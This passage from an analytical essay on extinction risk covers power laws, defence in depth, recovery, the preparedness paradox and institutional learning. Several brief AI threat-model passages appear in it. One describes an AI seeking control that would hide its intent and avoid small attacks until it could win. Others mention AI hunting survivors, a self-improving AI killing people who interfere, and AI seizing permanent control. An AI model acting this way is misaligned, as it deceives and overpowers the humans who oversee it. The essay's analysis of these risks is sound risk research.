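Going from 8 billion people to 100 takes about 26 halvings. On the figures above, the Black Death caused less than one. An extrapolation to extinction has to assume something about the other 25, and the survivors of each halving would not be a random sample of the original population.

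The first to die in a plague or a war tend to live in crowded cities or near the fighting. Those still alive after the population had halved many times would more often live on remote islands, have large stores of food, or happen to be immune. Hanson's soft cutoff reflects such differences, and he lists distance, stockpiled wealth, health and military strength among the things that might make some people much harder to kill. His hard cutoff suits hazards against which these differences hardly matter. *Islands as refuges for surviving* looks for existing islands where isolation could protect people from various kinds of disaster.

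Many hazards also weaken as the population falls. If each patient infects three others, an epidemic starts to shrink once contacts fall by more than two-thirds. Armies run out of recruits and fuel. In a famine, each death leaves more of the remaining food for others.

Thinning out a population can also endanger the survivors. Hanson argues that modern societies depend on many specialised systems, such as electricity, water and medicine, and that a long failure of one can make the others fail. In his example, only one in fifty of those who survive the initial disruption also survives the social collapse that follows. Humanity could then die out because too few people were left to carry on the species. Hanson assumes that 100 people living close together could be enough, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas, but if the survivors were scattered and unable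 to meet, it might take many thousands. The soft cutoff may therefore be too optimistic for a hazard that kills people and also destroys what the survivors need to live.

A hazard that seeks out survivors, like the AI systems in the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, would not fade as the number of survivors fell, since more effort could go into finding each one. These data sets contain no example of such a hazard, because nobody behind the wars in them was trying to kill the whole species. The hard cutoff may be closer to the truth for this kind of hazard, but its figure of 1 in 35 would still be meaningless, because the odds would depend on whether anyone gained the power to kill everyone and wanted to use it.

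### Whether smaller disasters come first

Power laws also give some reason for hope. If disasters come in all sizes and smaller ones are more common, a smaller one will probably strike before a total one, and people will have a chance to prepare. Even with a hard cutoff and an exponent of 0.53, the first disaster to kill more than 10 million people would have only a 1 in 35 chance of killing everyone. With an exponent of 1, the chance would be 1 in 800.

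It is less certain that a nearly total disaster would come first as a warning. On the same assumptions, about one in three disasters that kill more than a billion people would kill everyone if the exponent is 0.53, and one in eight if it is 1. Humanity could easily see many disasters that each kill tens of millions of people and then one that kills everyone, with nothing in between.

By the same argument, a lack of smaller disasters is reassuring. Suppose a hazard killed everyone once in 1,000 years on average, and the sizes of its disasters had an exponent of 1. It would kill more than 10 million people in about four years out of every five. At an exponent of 0.53, it would do so about once in 29 years. A long period without any such disaster would therefore be good evidence that a disaster that kills everyone is much rarer than once in 1,000 years.

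This method works for hazards that come in all sizes, such as asteroid impacts, wars and natural epidemics. Asteroid impact energies, for example, have an exponent of about 1, and small strikes vastly outnumber large ones. Hanson adds that large wars and plagues often begin as small ones that go wrong, so stopping the small ones may be the best way to stop the large. But preparing for small disasters can make large ones worse. Staying put is good advice in a small office fire but was bad advice in the World Trade Center. Hanson also notes that nuclear weapons may discourage small wars and encourage large ones. If so, deterrence prevents some of the smaller wars that would have served as a warning.

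The argument from smaller disasters fails for hazards that have no visible effects below some threshold. A piece of uranium just short of the critical mass shows no visible change, but a slightly larger piece can sustain a chain reaction. The deliberate release of several designed pathogens, one of the routes to extinction that the RAND team considered, comes close to this pattern. Somebody who wanted to kill everyone would have good reason to avoid a small attack first, because it would alert the world. An AI system that sought control but could not yet win it would have the same reason to wait. An accident, such as a laboratory leak, might expose such a plan early, but a power law fitted to past epidemics gives no estimate of how likely that is. For hazards of this kind, people should expect no smaller disasters whether or not a total one is close, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and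 the absence of smaller disasters is not reassuring.

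## Recovering from disasters and preventing them

If a hazard gives no smaller warnings, people have to stop it before it starts or very soon afterwards. People have prevented some very large disasters, but usually after earlier harm had taught them how. The common sceptical claim that history has only tested recovery is therefore half right. The record of recovery is also weaker than it looks, because no society has had to rebuild after a disaster that ruined every other society too.

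### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence that a hazard has to get through before it can end the species. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response makes it less likely to grow into a global catastrophe that threatens civilisation. Resilience makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors who can't recover. The chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

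P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(spreads worldwide, given a start) × P(nobody survives, given worldwide spread)

Suppose a hazard has a 10 percent chance of starting, a 10 percent chance of spreading worldwide if it starts, and a 1 percent chance of leaving no survivors if it spreads. The chance of extinction is then 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. A second hazard has the same chances of starting and spreading but leaves no refuge, so its chance of leaving no survivors if it spreads is 100 percent. Its chance of causing extinction is 1 percent, a hundred times as high. People could bring that down to 1 in 10,000 by cutting the chances of starting and spreading from 10 percent to 1 percent each.

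Past disasters are a poor guide to the last factor, the chance that a worldwide disaster kills everyone. In a hypothetical world with 100 possible hazards, each has a 10 percent chance of starting. Ninety-nine of them have a 10 percent chance of spreading worldwide and cannot kill everyone. The other always spreads and kills everyone if it starts, so historians could only ever have studied the 99. The average chance of spreading is about 11 percent, and the average chance of killing everyone is 1 percent. Multiplying these averages by the 10 percent chance of starting gives an extinction risk of about 0.01 percent per hazard. The true average is 0.1 percent, because the hazard that kills everyone is also the one that always spreads.

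The formula also helps decide where to spend money. Halving any one factor halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which factor a given sum could halve most often. Response can do little against a large asteroid, which would damage the whole planet almost at once, so they would spend on deflecting it and on securing food. An epidemic spreads through many small steps, so an early response can help a great deal. If the budget is large enough, they usually favour spending substantially on all three layers, since the easiest improvements in any one layer soon run out.

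One of their examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. Prevention would fail because nobody foresaw the harm, and response would fail because a single technical step made the system so powerful. At the last layer, they class it as an "agency risk", meaning a hazard that deliberately seeks out survivors.

Shelters are the obvious way to strengthen the last layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a proposal for permanently occupied, self-sufficient underground refuges, but also an argument that new shelters would add little to the protection that submarines, isolated peoples and existing shelters already provide. Some places are also safer than others, although *No Place to Hide?* finds nowhere on Earth that is resilient to every global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range of scenarios, but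 even it would need international trade. Several qualities that protect a place also conflict with one another.

### Which layer each case tested

The table sorts some well-known cases by the layer they tested and by when people acted.

| Case | What it tested | When people acted |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | Recovery | After the deaths |
| Germany and Japan after 1945 | Recovery | After the destruction |
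| Covid-19 | Response | After the disease had begun to spread between countries |
| Smallpox eradication | Prevention of further outbreaks | After centuries of deaths |
| Montreal Protocol | Prevention | After measurable damage to the ozone layer, before most of the harm to people |
| Asteroid surveys | Prevention | Before any large impact in recorded history |

The nuclear peace also belongs under prevention, although it began only after two cities had been destroyed.

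### What recovery drew on

Europe took roughly two centuries to regain its pre-Black Death population, and England took longer. Living standards recovered much sooner. The survivors inherited the fields, tools, animals and buildings of the dead, and over the following century the real wages of English labourers roughly doubled. West Germany and Japan recovered faster from the Second World War, and their average incomes had passed prewar levels by the mid-1950s. Bombing had wrecked city centres more thoroughly than industrial machinery, millions of skilled workers were still alive, and the United States supplied food, credit and a market for exports.

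These recoveries depended on survivors, neighbours who had suffered less, stored knowledge and time. Extinction would leave no survivors or neighbours, so nobody could use the remaining books and machines, and no length of time would bring people back. If AI systems took permanent control instead, the survivors might still have their knowledge and plenty of time, but no outside power could help them and they would not be free to rebuild.

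Even the last layer of defence has hardly been tested. The Black Death never reached the Americas or Australia, and the Second World War left North American industry intact. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reserve the term "severe global catastrophe" for events that might threaten the future of civilisation, and arguably nothing in recorded history qualifies. They leave open how likely it is that civilisation would never recover from one. They also warn that a second catastrophe soon after the first could cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. History therefore shows that people can rebuild part of the world with help from the rest of it, which doesn't establish that humanity could manage an extinction-level disaster.

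### Responding to Covid-19

The global response to Covid-19 had mixed results. The World Health Organization estimates that in 2020 and 2021 the pandemic caused 14.9 million deaths beyond the number expected in normal years, or about 0.2 percent of humanity. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

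But inventing a vaccine was only part of the task. More than two-thirds of those excess deaths came in 2021, after the first vaccines had arrived, while most people in poor countries were still waiting for a dose. The virus had reached every inhabited continent within about two months of its discovery. In 2003, health authorities had contained SARS, a related disease, after about 8,000 cases and fewer than 800 deaths. People with SARS were most infectious when they were plainly ill, so doctors could find and isolate them, whereas people with Covid-19 often passed it on before they felt sick.

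Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already noted before the pandemic that a hazard can spread further if its early stages don't look dangerous. They also recommended keeping response teams and plans ready, and storing the plans where the disaster cannot destroy them. For example, a plan for a power cut should not be stored only on a computer.

Covid-19 is evidence that scientists can develop a vaccine for a new virus within a year, and that governments may fail to contain one in its first two months. Which matters more depends on the hazard. A vaccine after eleven months saves many lives if the disease kills fewer than one patient in a hundred. If the disease killed most patients, the factories and hospitals needed to make and deliver the vaccine might have stopped working by then.

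### Three successes of prevention

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killing about 2 million. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated everyone around each one. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. At the 1967 rate, smallpox would have killed about 90 million more people since 1980. Both the United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign, so it is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common danger. But people had known the danger for centuries and had used a vaccine since 1796. The virus also had no animal host that could reinfect people, and its rash made patients easy to find.

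The depletion of the ozone layer is a closer parallel to a hazard from new technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs under the Montreal Protocol. They acted after the damage to the ozone layer had been detected but before most of the expected cancers and crop losses had occurred.

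Researchers have since used "world avoided" models to estimate what would have happened without the treaty. In a well-known 2009 study, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA let the production of ozone-destroying gases grow by 3 percent a year and simulated the atmosphere up to 2065. By then the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern summers at middle latitudes. The model did not predict human extinction, and its result assumes that industry would have kept expanding production as the damage grew. But even if production had grown much more slowly, the treaty would have prevented a great deal of harm.

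Prevention worked partly because chemists had time to identify the threat. In his Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. If industry had developed similar compounds based on bromine, he thought, the world could have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the cause. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can act on a scientific warning, but they had time to act partly because industry happened to choose chlorine compounds.

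Asteroid surveys are the clearest case of prevention aimed at an extinction-level hazard. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. By 2011 it had succeeded, and astronomers had found none on course to hit Earth in the coming century. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

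The evidence for planetary defence is the catalogue of asteroids and the change in Dimorphos's orbit. The absence of a large impact since 1998 is not evidence that the surveys work, because such impacts are so rare that there would almost certainly have been none anyway. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have more than 200,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and nobody has shown that a spacecraft could deflect it. The surveys do show that people sometimes act against an extinction-level hazard before it has hurt them, but unlike some other hazards, asteroids follow predictable paths and don't react to being watched.

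In each of these cases, people understood the hazard before they controlled it. Helm (2016) observes in *Managing Extraordinary Risks* that people can act in advance only if they know a risk exists, whether from analysis, historical experience or evidence of a specific threat. According to *The Rise of Resilience* (2010), prevention draws on the knowledge most communities already have of the hazards around them. If nobody has experienced a danger, people can learn about it only from analysis and early evidence.

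### The preparedness paradox

When people prepare well enough to prevent a disaster, nothing happens, and others may conclude that the preparations were a waste. This is often called the preparedness paradox. A list of past disasters includes every failure of prevention but few of its successes, so the record may make institutions look worse than they are.

The standard example is the Year 2000 problem. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and few serious failures occurred when the date came. The United States temporarily could not process images from some of its spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

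Sceptics note that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on Y2K repairs and had hardly any more trouble. The economist John Quiggin later argued that most systems should have been fixed only after they failed. Defenders of the repairs reply that software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, so countries that did little benefited from work done elsewhere. Some of those countries also depended less on old computers, and late starters could copy solutions that others had paid for.

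A quiet New Year was likely whether the repairs had prevented serious trouble or there had never been much danger, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. What happened before the repairs is better evidence. When the carmaker Chrysler tested one of its plants by setting the clocks forward to the end of 1999, the security system shut down and no one could get in or out. Tests like this showed that some of the faults were real. The comparison between countries suggests that many of the others were minor or cheap to repair, even allowing for shared fixes. Neither the tests nor the comparison shows that the programmers averted a catastrophe.

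Anyone who credits institutions with preventing a disaster should be able to point to evidence of this kind. It exists for smallpox because the yearly death toll was known, and for the ozone layer because scientists could measure both the gases and the damage. Without such evidence, people could use the paradox to justify any amount of spending, since every disaster that didn't happen would count as a success. Quiggin's advice to wait and then repair assumes that people would still be able to make the repair after a failure. That assumption was reasonable for office computers, but whether it holds for extinction-level hazards is the point in dispute.

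### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), gave the best-known argument for learning from failures instead of trying to prevent them all. He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and coming back stronger). His concept of resilience is much broader than the last layer in the three-layer model. It covers most of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call response, as well as learning for next time.

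Wildavsky thought that nobody could be certain in advance which activities were safe, and that the same activity often brings both harm and safety. A new drug may injure some patients and save many more, so a regulator who forbids it also causes deaths. The review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) explains another of Wildavsky's principles, the "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks. For example, companies fail so that an economy can adapt. Wildavsky also argued that wealthier societies are safer, so precautions that slow growth can cause deaths. Katzman, in a review of *Searching for Safety*, agrees that this is true on average but doubts that extra wealth always helps, since Utah was poorer than Nevada and its people lived longer.

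Wildavsky did allow for anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Smallpox, ozone loss and asteroids meet this test fairly well, so he could have supported prevention in its most successful cases. Dangers from unfamiliar technology usually fail the test, because people can neither predict them well nor be sure of the remedy. For those, he recommended trying things on a small scale and learning from the errors.

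The rule of sacrifice works only if the larger system survives the loss of a part. When a company fails, other people in the economy can learn from it, but if humanity goes extinct, no one is left to learn. Short adds the objections that societies have become safer partly because governments monitored public health in advance, that backups protect a system only if they don't all fail together, and that some environmental damage may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

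Wildavsky had seen this problem ten years earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when a small error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. But they worried that, because there is no limit to the disasters people can imagine, a society could exhaust itself guarding against ones that would never have happened. In *Trial Without Error*, written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) compared people who refuse all risk to a film gangster who warns an accomplice that "your first mistake will be your last". He suggested guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous possibilities and relying on resilience for the rest.

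The gangster's warning is literally true of an extinction-level hazard. By Wildavsky's own standard, such hazards are among the most dangerous and deserve anticipation. His objection still applies to choosing which feared disasters to take seriously, as people have had to do whenever somebody warned that an experiment might end the world.

### Resilience in AI policy

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI. They follow the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which come before harm, and liability and resilience, which come after it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. The OECD also argues for resilience, on the grounds that AI and digital technology will bring problems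 that governments cannot anticipate with their usual tools.

Much of the work of resilience has to start before any harm occurs, although Marchant and Stevens class resilience as something that comes afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the free press and other foundations of democracy, build technical expertise, and require companies to report harmful incidents. They also want early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They expect these measures to help whatever AI turns out to be like. Other measures, such as releasing powerful models openly, promoting competition and dividing authority among several regulators, would prevent any one company or agency from becoming a single point of failure.

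They admit that this last group could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people. If such a system is possible, spreading powerful AI widely would weaken prevention in order to strengthen response. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model once others have copied it, so governments could change the policy only for future models.

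Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands has dangers of its own. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, enforcement would become harsher as the cost of building it fell, and a flaw in one dominant model could affect everyone who relied on it. They also discuss catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They call this risk "speculative" because it might actually be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

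The asteroid YR4 shows that a speculative risk can deserve close attention until people find out whether it is real. The case is unusually favourable because observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous. With AI, researchers would have to find out whether the risk is real before anybody built a system capable of catastrophe, or study such a system where it could do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary testing and gradual adoption to make this possible. If they are right, their policy gives people many chances to correct mistakes. Otherwise, only their broader measures, such as better expertise and earlier warnings, would still be useful.

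### Whether people can afford to react

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that we cannot manage existential risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. His reason, which he also gave in 2002, is that nobody gets a second try. People would need the foresight to recognise new threats, and the will to act decisively and bear the costs before anything had gone wrong.

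Bostrom is right that people cannot learn from an extinction after it happens, but they can react to earlier signs of one. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in reaction to a hole in the ozone layer, and NASA's asteroid survey followed a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994. An epidemic that could kill everyone would still begin with a few patients, and health workers can try to stop it at that stage. The reactive approach is hopeless only if the first visible sign comes too late, which depends on how early signs appear and how fast the damage grows.

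Practice with lesser disasters could also help indirectly. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a civilisation that avoids or deals well with nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage will be better prepared for an extinction-level threat, because it will have more resources, better foresight and more experience of cooperation. This is a reasonable defence of the view that surviving lesser disasters is reassuring, since a laboratory network built for influenza can also detect an engineered virus. The defence is weaker for hazards that require different tools or develop faster than any existing institution can respond.

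Acting early against one danger can also leave people exposed to others. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that existential risk depends on a society's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard. Blocking one route to disaster may give governments a false sense of security while weak institutions leave other routes open. AI surveillance, for instance, might catch somebody making a deadly virus but also help a totalitarian regime keep power permanently. These risks are a reason not to rely on a single preventive measure, but strengthening institutions in general would not stop an asteroid.

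*Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds the two approaches about equally suitable for unlikely catastrophes, and the three-layer model explains why a society may need both. But some hazards offer no safe experience to learn from. As Wildavsky wrote in a 1979 letter, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." Theory can be enough to raise an alarm, as it was for CFCs eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But the hole still surprised scientists, because their models predicted a slow thinning of the ozone layer and did not include the reactions that destroy ozone quickly over Antarctica.

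## How institutions learn from failures they survive

People who find humanity's record of survival reassuring also rely on the idea that institutions get better at handling danger by learning from the failures they live through. For that to happen, a failure has to occur and leave survivors, somebody has to notice it, investigators have to trace its cause, people in charge have to change a rule or a design, and their successors have to keep the change.

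If an institution succeeds 80 percent of the time at each step (noticing a failure, tracing its cause, making a change and keeping it), only 41 percent of failures (0.8^4) lead to a lasting correction. After five failures, though, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one has led to a lasting correction. An institution that learns well over many failures may therefore still learn nothing from the next one.

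### Commercial aviation

Airlines have become steadily safer for half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated a passenger's chance of dying per boarding, and MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their figures.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
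| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Airlines had to learn to notice the failures that killed no one. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington descended too early after a misunderstanding and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, so that pilots and controllers could admit mistakes to an agency with no power to punish them.

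Finding the cause of a failure can take more than one disaster. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers could not find the cause, so they modified the parts they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until metal fatigue split it open.

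Institutions may not fix a problem promptly even when they know its cause. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and in October 2018 this led to a crash off Indonesia that killed 189 people. Investigators suspected the software within weeks. The Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying, and a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 more.

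Barnett attributes the long improvement to technology such as collision-avoidance systems, to training, and to the work of regulators and accident investigators. He and Reig Torra did not test how much each contributed, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from learning after accidents. One hint is that in 2018–2022, passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best group. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so better aircraft can hardly explain the whole gap. But the worst group's record includes both 737 MAX crashes, which involved an American design fault.

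### What NASA learned and lost

NASA's space shuttle programme shows how a correction can fail to last. In January 1986 hot gas escaped past rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket, and the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing 82 seconds after launch.

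The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes nearly the same history behind the Challenger and Columbia accidents, though their physical causes differed. The shuttle's designers had not expected O-ring erosion or foam strikes. When these first occurred, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Each safe return then made the damage seem more normal, even as it got worse. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found that gas had burned past the first O-ring and reached the second. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit a booster, and managers postponed the deadline for a remedy until after Columbia's flight.

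On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. Thiokol's managers voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA managers cancelled engineers' request for pictures of the damaged area. Both times, managers wanted proof that flying was unsafe, instead of the usual proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove it was unsafe because nobody had done the necessary tests.

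NASA had made many changes after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that later management decisions undid them. NASA moved work to contractors and cut the staff who supervised them, assuming the contractors would take on more responsibility for safety. The 87 missions that returned safely between the accidents also encouraged confidence, but they were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Columbia was the second loss in 113 shuttle missions, and even at that rate a run of 87 successes would happen about one time in five.

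The business scholar Francisco Polidoro has studied the same cycle in companies. UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that after a serious error, a firm focuses more on safety and less on goals such as efficiency, but that this effect weakens with time. UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) adds that regulators and journalists move on to other crises, while employees who remember the accident leave.

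The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA's renewed vigilance to fade too. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board made 29 recommendations, including 15 for NASA to carry out before the next flight, and called for an independent engineering authority. The US Navy shows that an institution can retain a lesson for much longer. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy began to require documented proof that the parts that keep water out of each submarine were sound. It has not lost a submarine certified under that programme.

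### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had previously run for 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a major event, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). Within six months of the accident, the industry's leaders formed INPO to inspect their own plants. They had a strong motive, since companies cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident, by Wallace's count.

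Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* describes INPO inspections lasting five or six weeks at each of 66 sites, every two years. INPO also ranks the plants from best to worst at a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success. His title refers to the fact that an accident at one plant could ruin all the companies.

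No American power reactor has had a comparable accident in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident would have had about an 8 percent chance of falling in the first 400 of the 4,900 total reactor-years. The record therefore moderately supports the claim that plants became safer. It doesn't show how much of any improvement came from INPO and how much from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, which also became stricter after the accident.

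Some critics think the improvement did not last. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that the accident opened the industry to public scrutiny but that Congress turned against strict regulation in the 1990s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in a reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had been growing for years. The NRC now plans to reduce its inspections, and Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that the NRC's chair defends this by saying the industry has a strong safety culture. NASA had made much the same assumption about its contractors.

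INPO had no authority over Soviet or Japanese plants, so it could not prevent the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. But someone in each country already knew about the danger. Tests in 1983 on a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's had shown that lowering the control rods, which should slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers did not correct the fault, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know about it when they pressed the emergency shutdown button.

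At Fukushima, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded a plant designed for a much smaller one. Three years earlier, the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, and managers had asked for more study instead of building higher defences. They could also have learned from France, where a storm in 1999 flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant and disabled some of its safety equipment. The industry had learned a great deal about operator training from the accident at Three Mile Island, but little about protecting plants from the sea.

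### Nuclear arms control

The American and Soviet governments learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when important messages between them took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had been reaching people through milk and other food, so the harm was plain to voters.

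The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to learn to talk in a crisis than to give up weapons. They went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled after 1963, to a peak of about 70,000 in 1986. The two countries accepted their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, but deep cuts came only near the end of the Cold War.

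By 2026 much of this structure was gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons (those designed to reach the other's homeland), expired on 5 February. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe its central limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. The United States wants a new agreement that deals with Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join disarmament talks until the United States and Russia make cuts.

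Responsible Statecraft says both countries appear to be keeping informally to the old limits on weapons, with no legal duty to do so and no way to check. *Садитесь, тройка!*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says they don't have even an unspoken understanding. Both accounts could be right if each government is keeping to the limits by its own choice. Kommersant adds that some Cold War agreements on preventing war through miscalculation, including one from 1971, are still in force. They have outlasted the limits on weapons, perhaps because they require so little of the signatories.

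Wider diplomacy has also stalled. In May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, ended their review conference without agreement. This was the third failure in a row (Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, *The NPT after New York*). The Arms Control Association attributes the latest failure to an argument over Iran (*States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026).

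On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, they declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing the risk, but announced no limits on weapons. Xi Jinping also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) doubted that the meeting would settle the three countries' main disputes.

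### Five conditions for learning

These histories suggest five conditions that make learning from failure possible.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| People can see the failure | Airliner crashes | The control-rod fault, which Chernobyl's operators did not know about |
| Investigators can trace the cause | Second Comet crash | First Comet crash |
| People have the time and means to act before the next failure | The hotline, agreed eight months after the Cuban crisis | Covid-19, which spread faster than governments acted |
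| The next hazard resembles the last | Later flights of the same type of aircraft | The flood at Fukushima, after an industry had concentrated on operators' errors |
| Those who can act bear the cost of failure | American nuclear companies after 1979 | Early factory owners, who left the cost of accidents to their workers |

An institution can meet most of these conditions and still fail. NASA could see the foam strikes, had years to study them and knew that another accident would threaten the whole programme. It could also have learned from Challenger, if its managers recognised that the foam problem resembled the earlier problem with a rubber seal. Columbia's engineers recognised that the strike was outside all previous experience, but they had too little power to act.

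When a condition for learning is missing, the harm to learning is more predictable. If a hazard produces no survivable failures, people can draw only on experience with similar hazards.

### What made nuclear weapons governable

Nuclear weapons met several of these conditions because of how they work. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and separating it takes a large industrial plant, which inspectors can monitor and spies can look for. Partly for this reason, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

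Nuclear tests are also hard to hide because they spread radioactive particles or shake the ground. In 1949, an American aircraft found traces of the first Soviet test within days. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that governments could detect from a distance. It allowed underground testing to continue, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell small underground tests from earthquakes.

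Leaders also knew what the weapon did. The forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* argues that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a later nuclear war less likely because nobody could doubt the horror. Its author admits to not having researched the question. The idea is plausible, but the bombings also showed how much power the weapon gave its owner, and Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme within weeks. Finally, any leader who attacked another nuclear power had to expect retaliation, so the people deciding whether to attack were at risk themselves.

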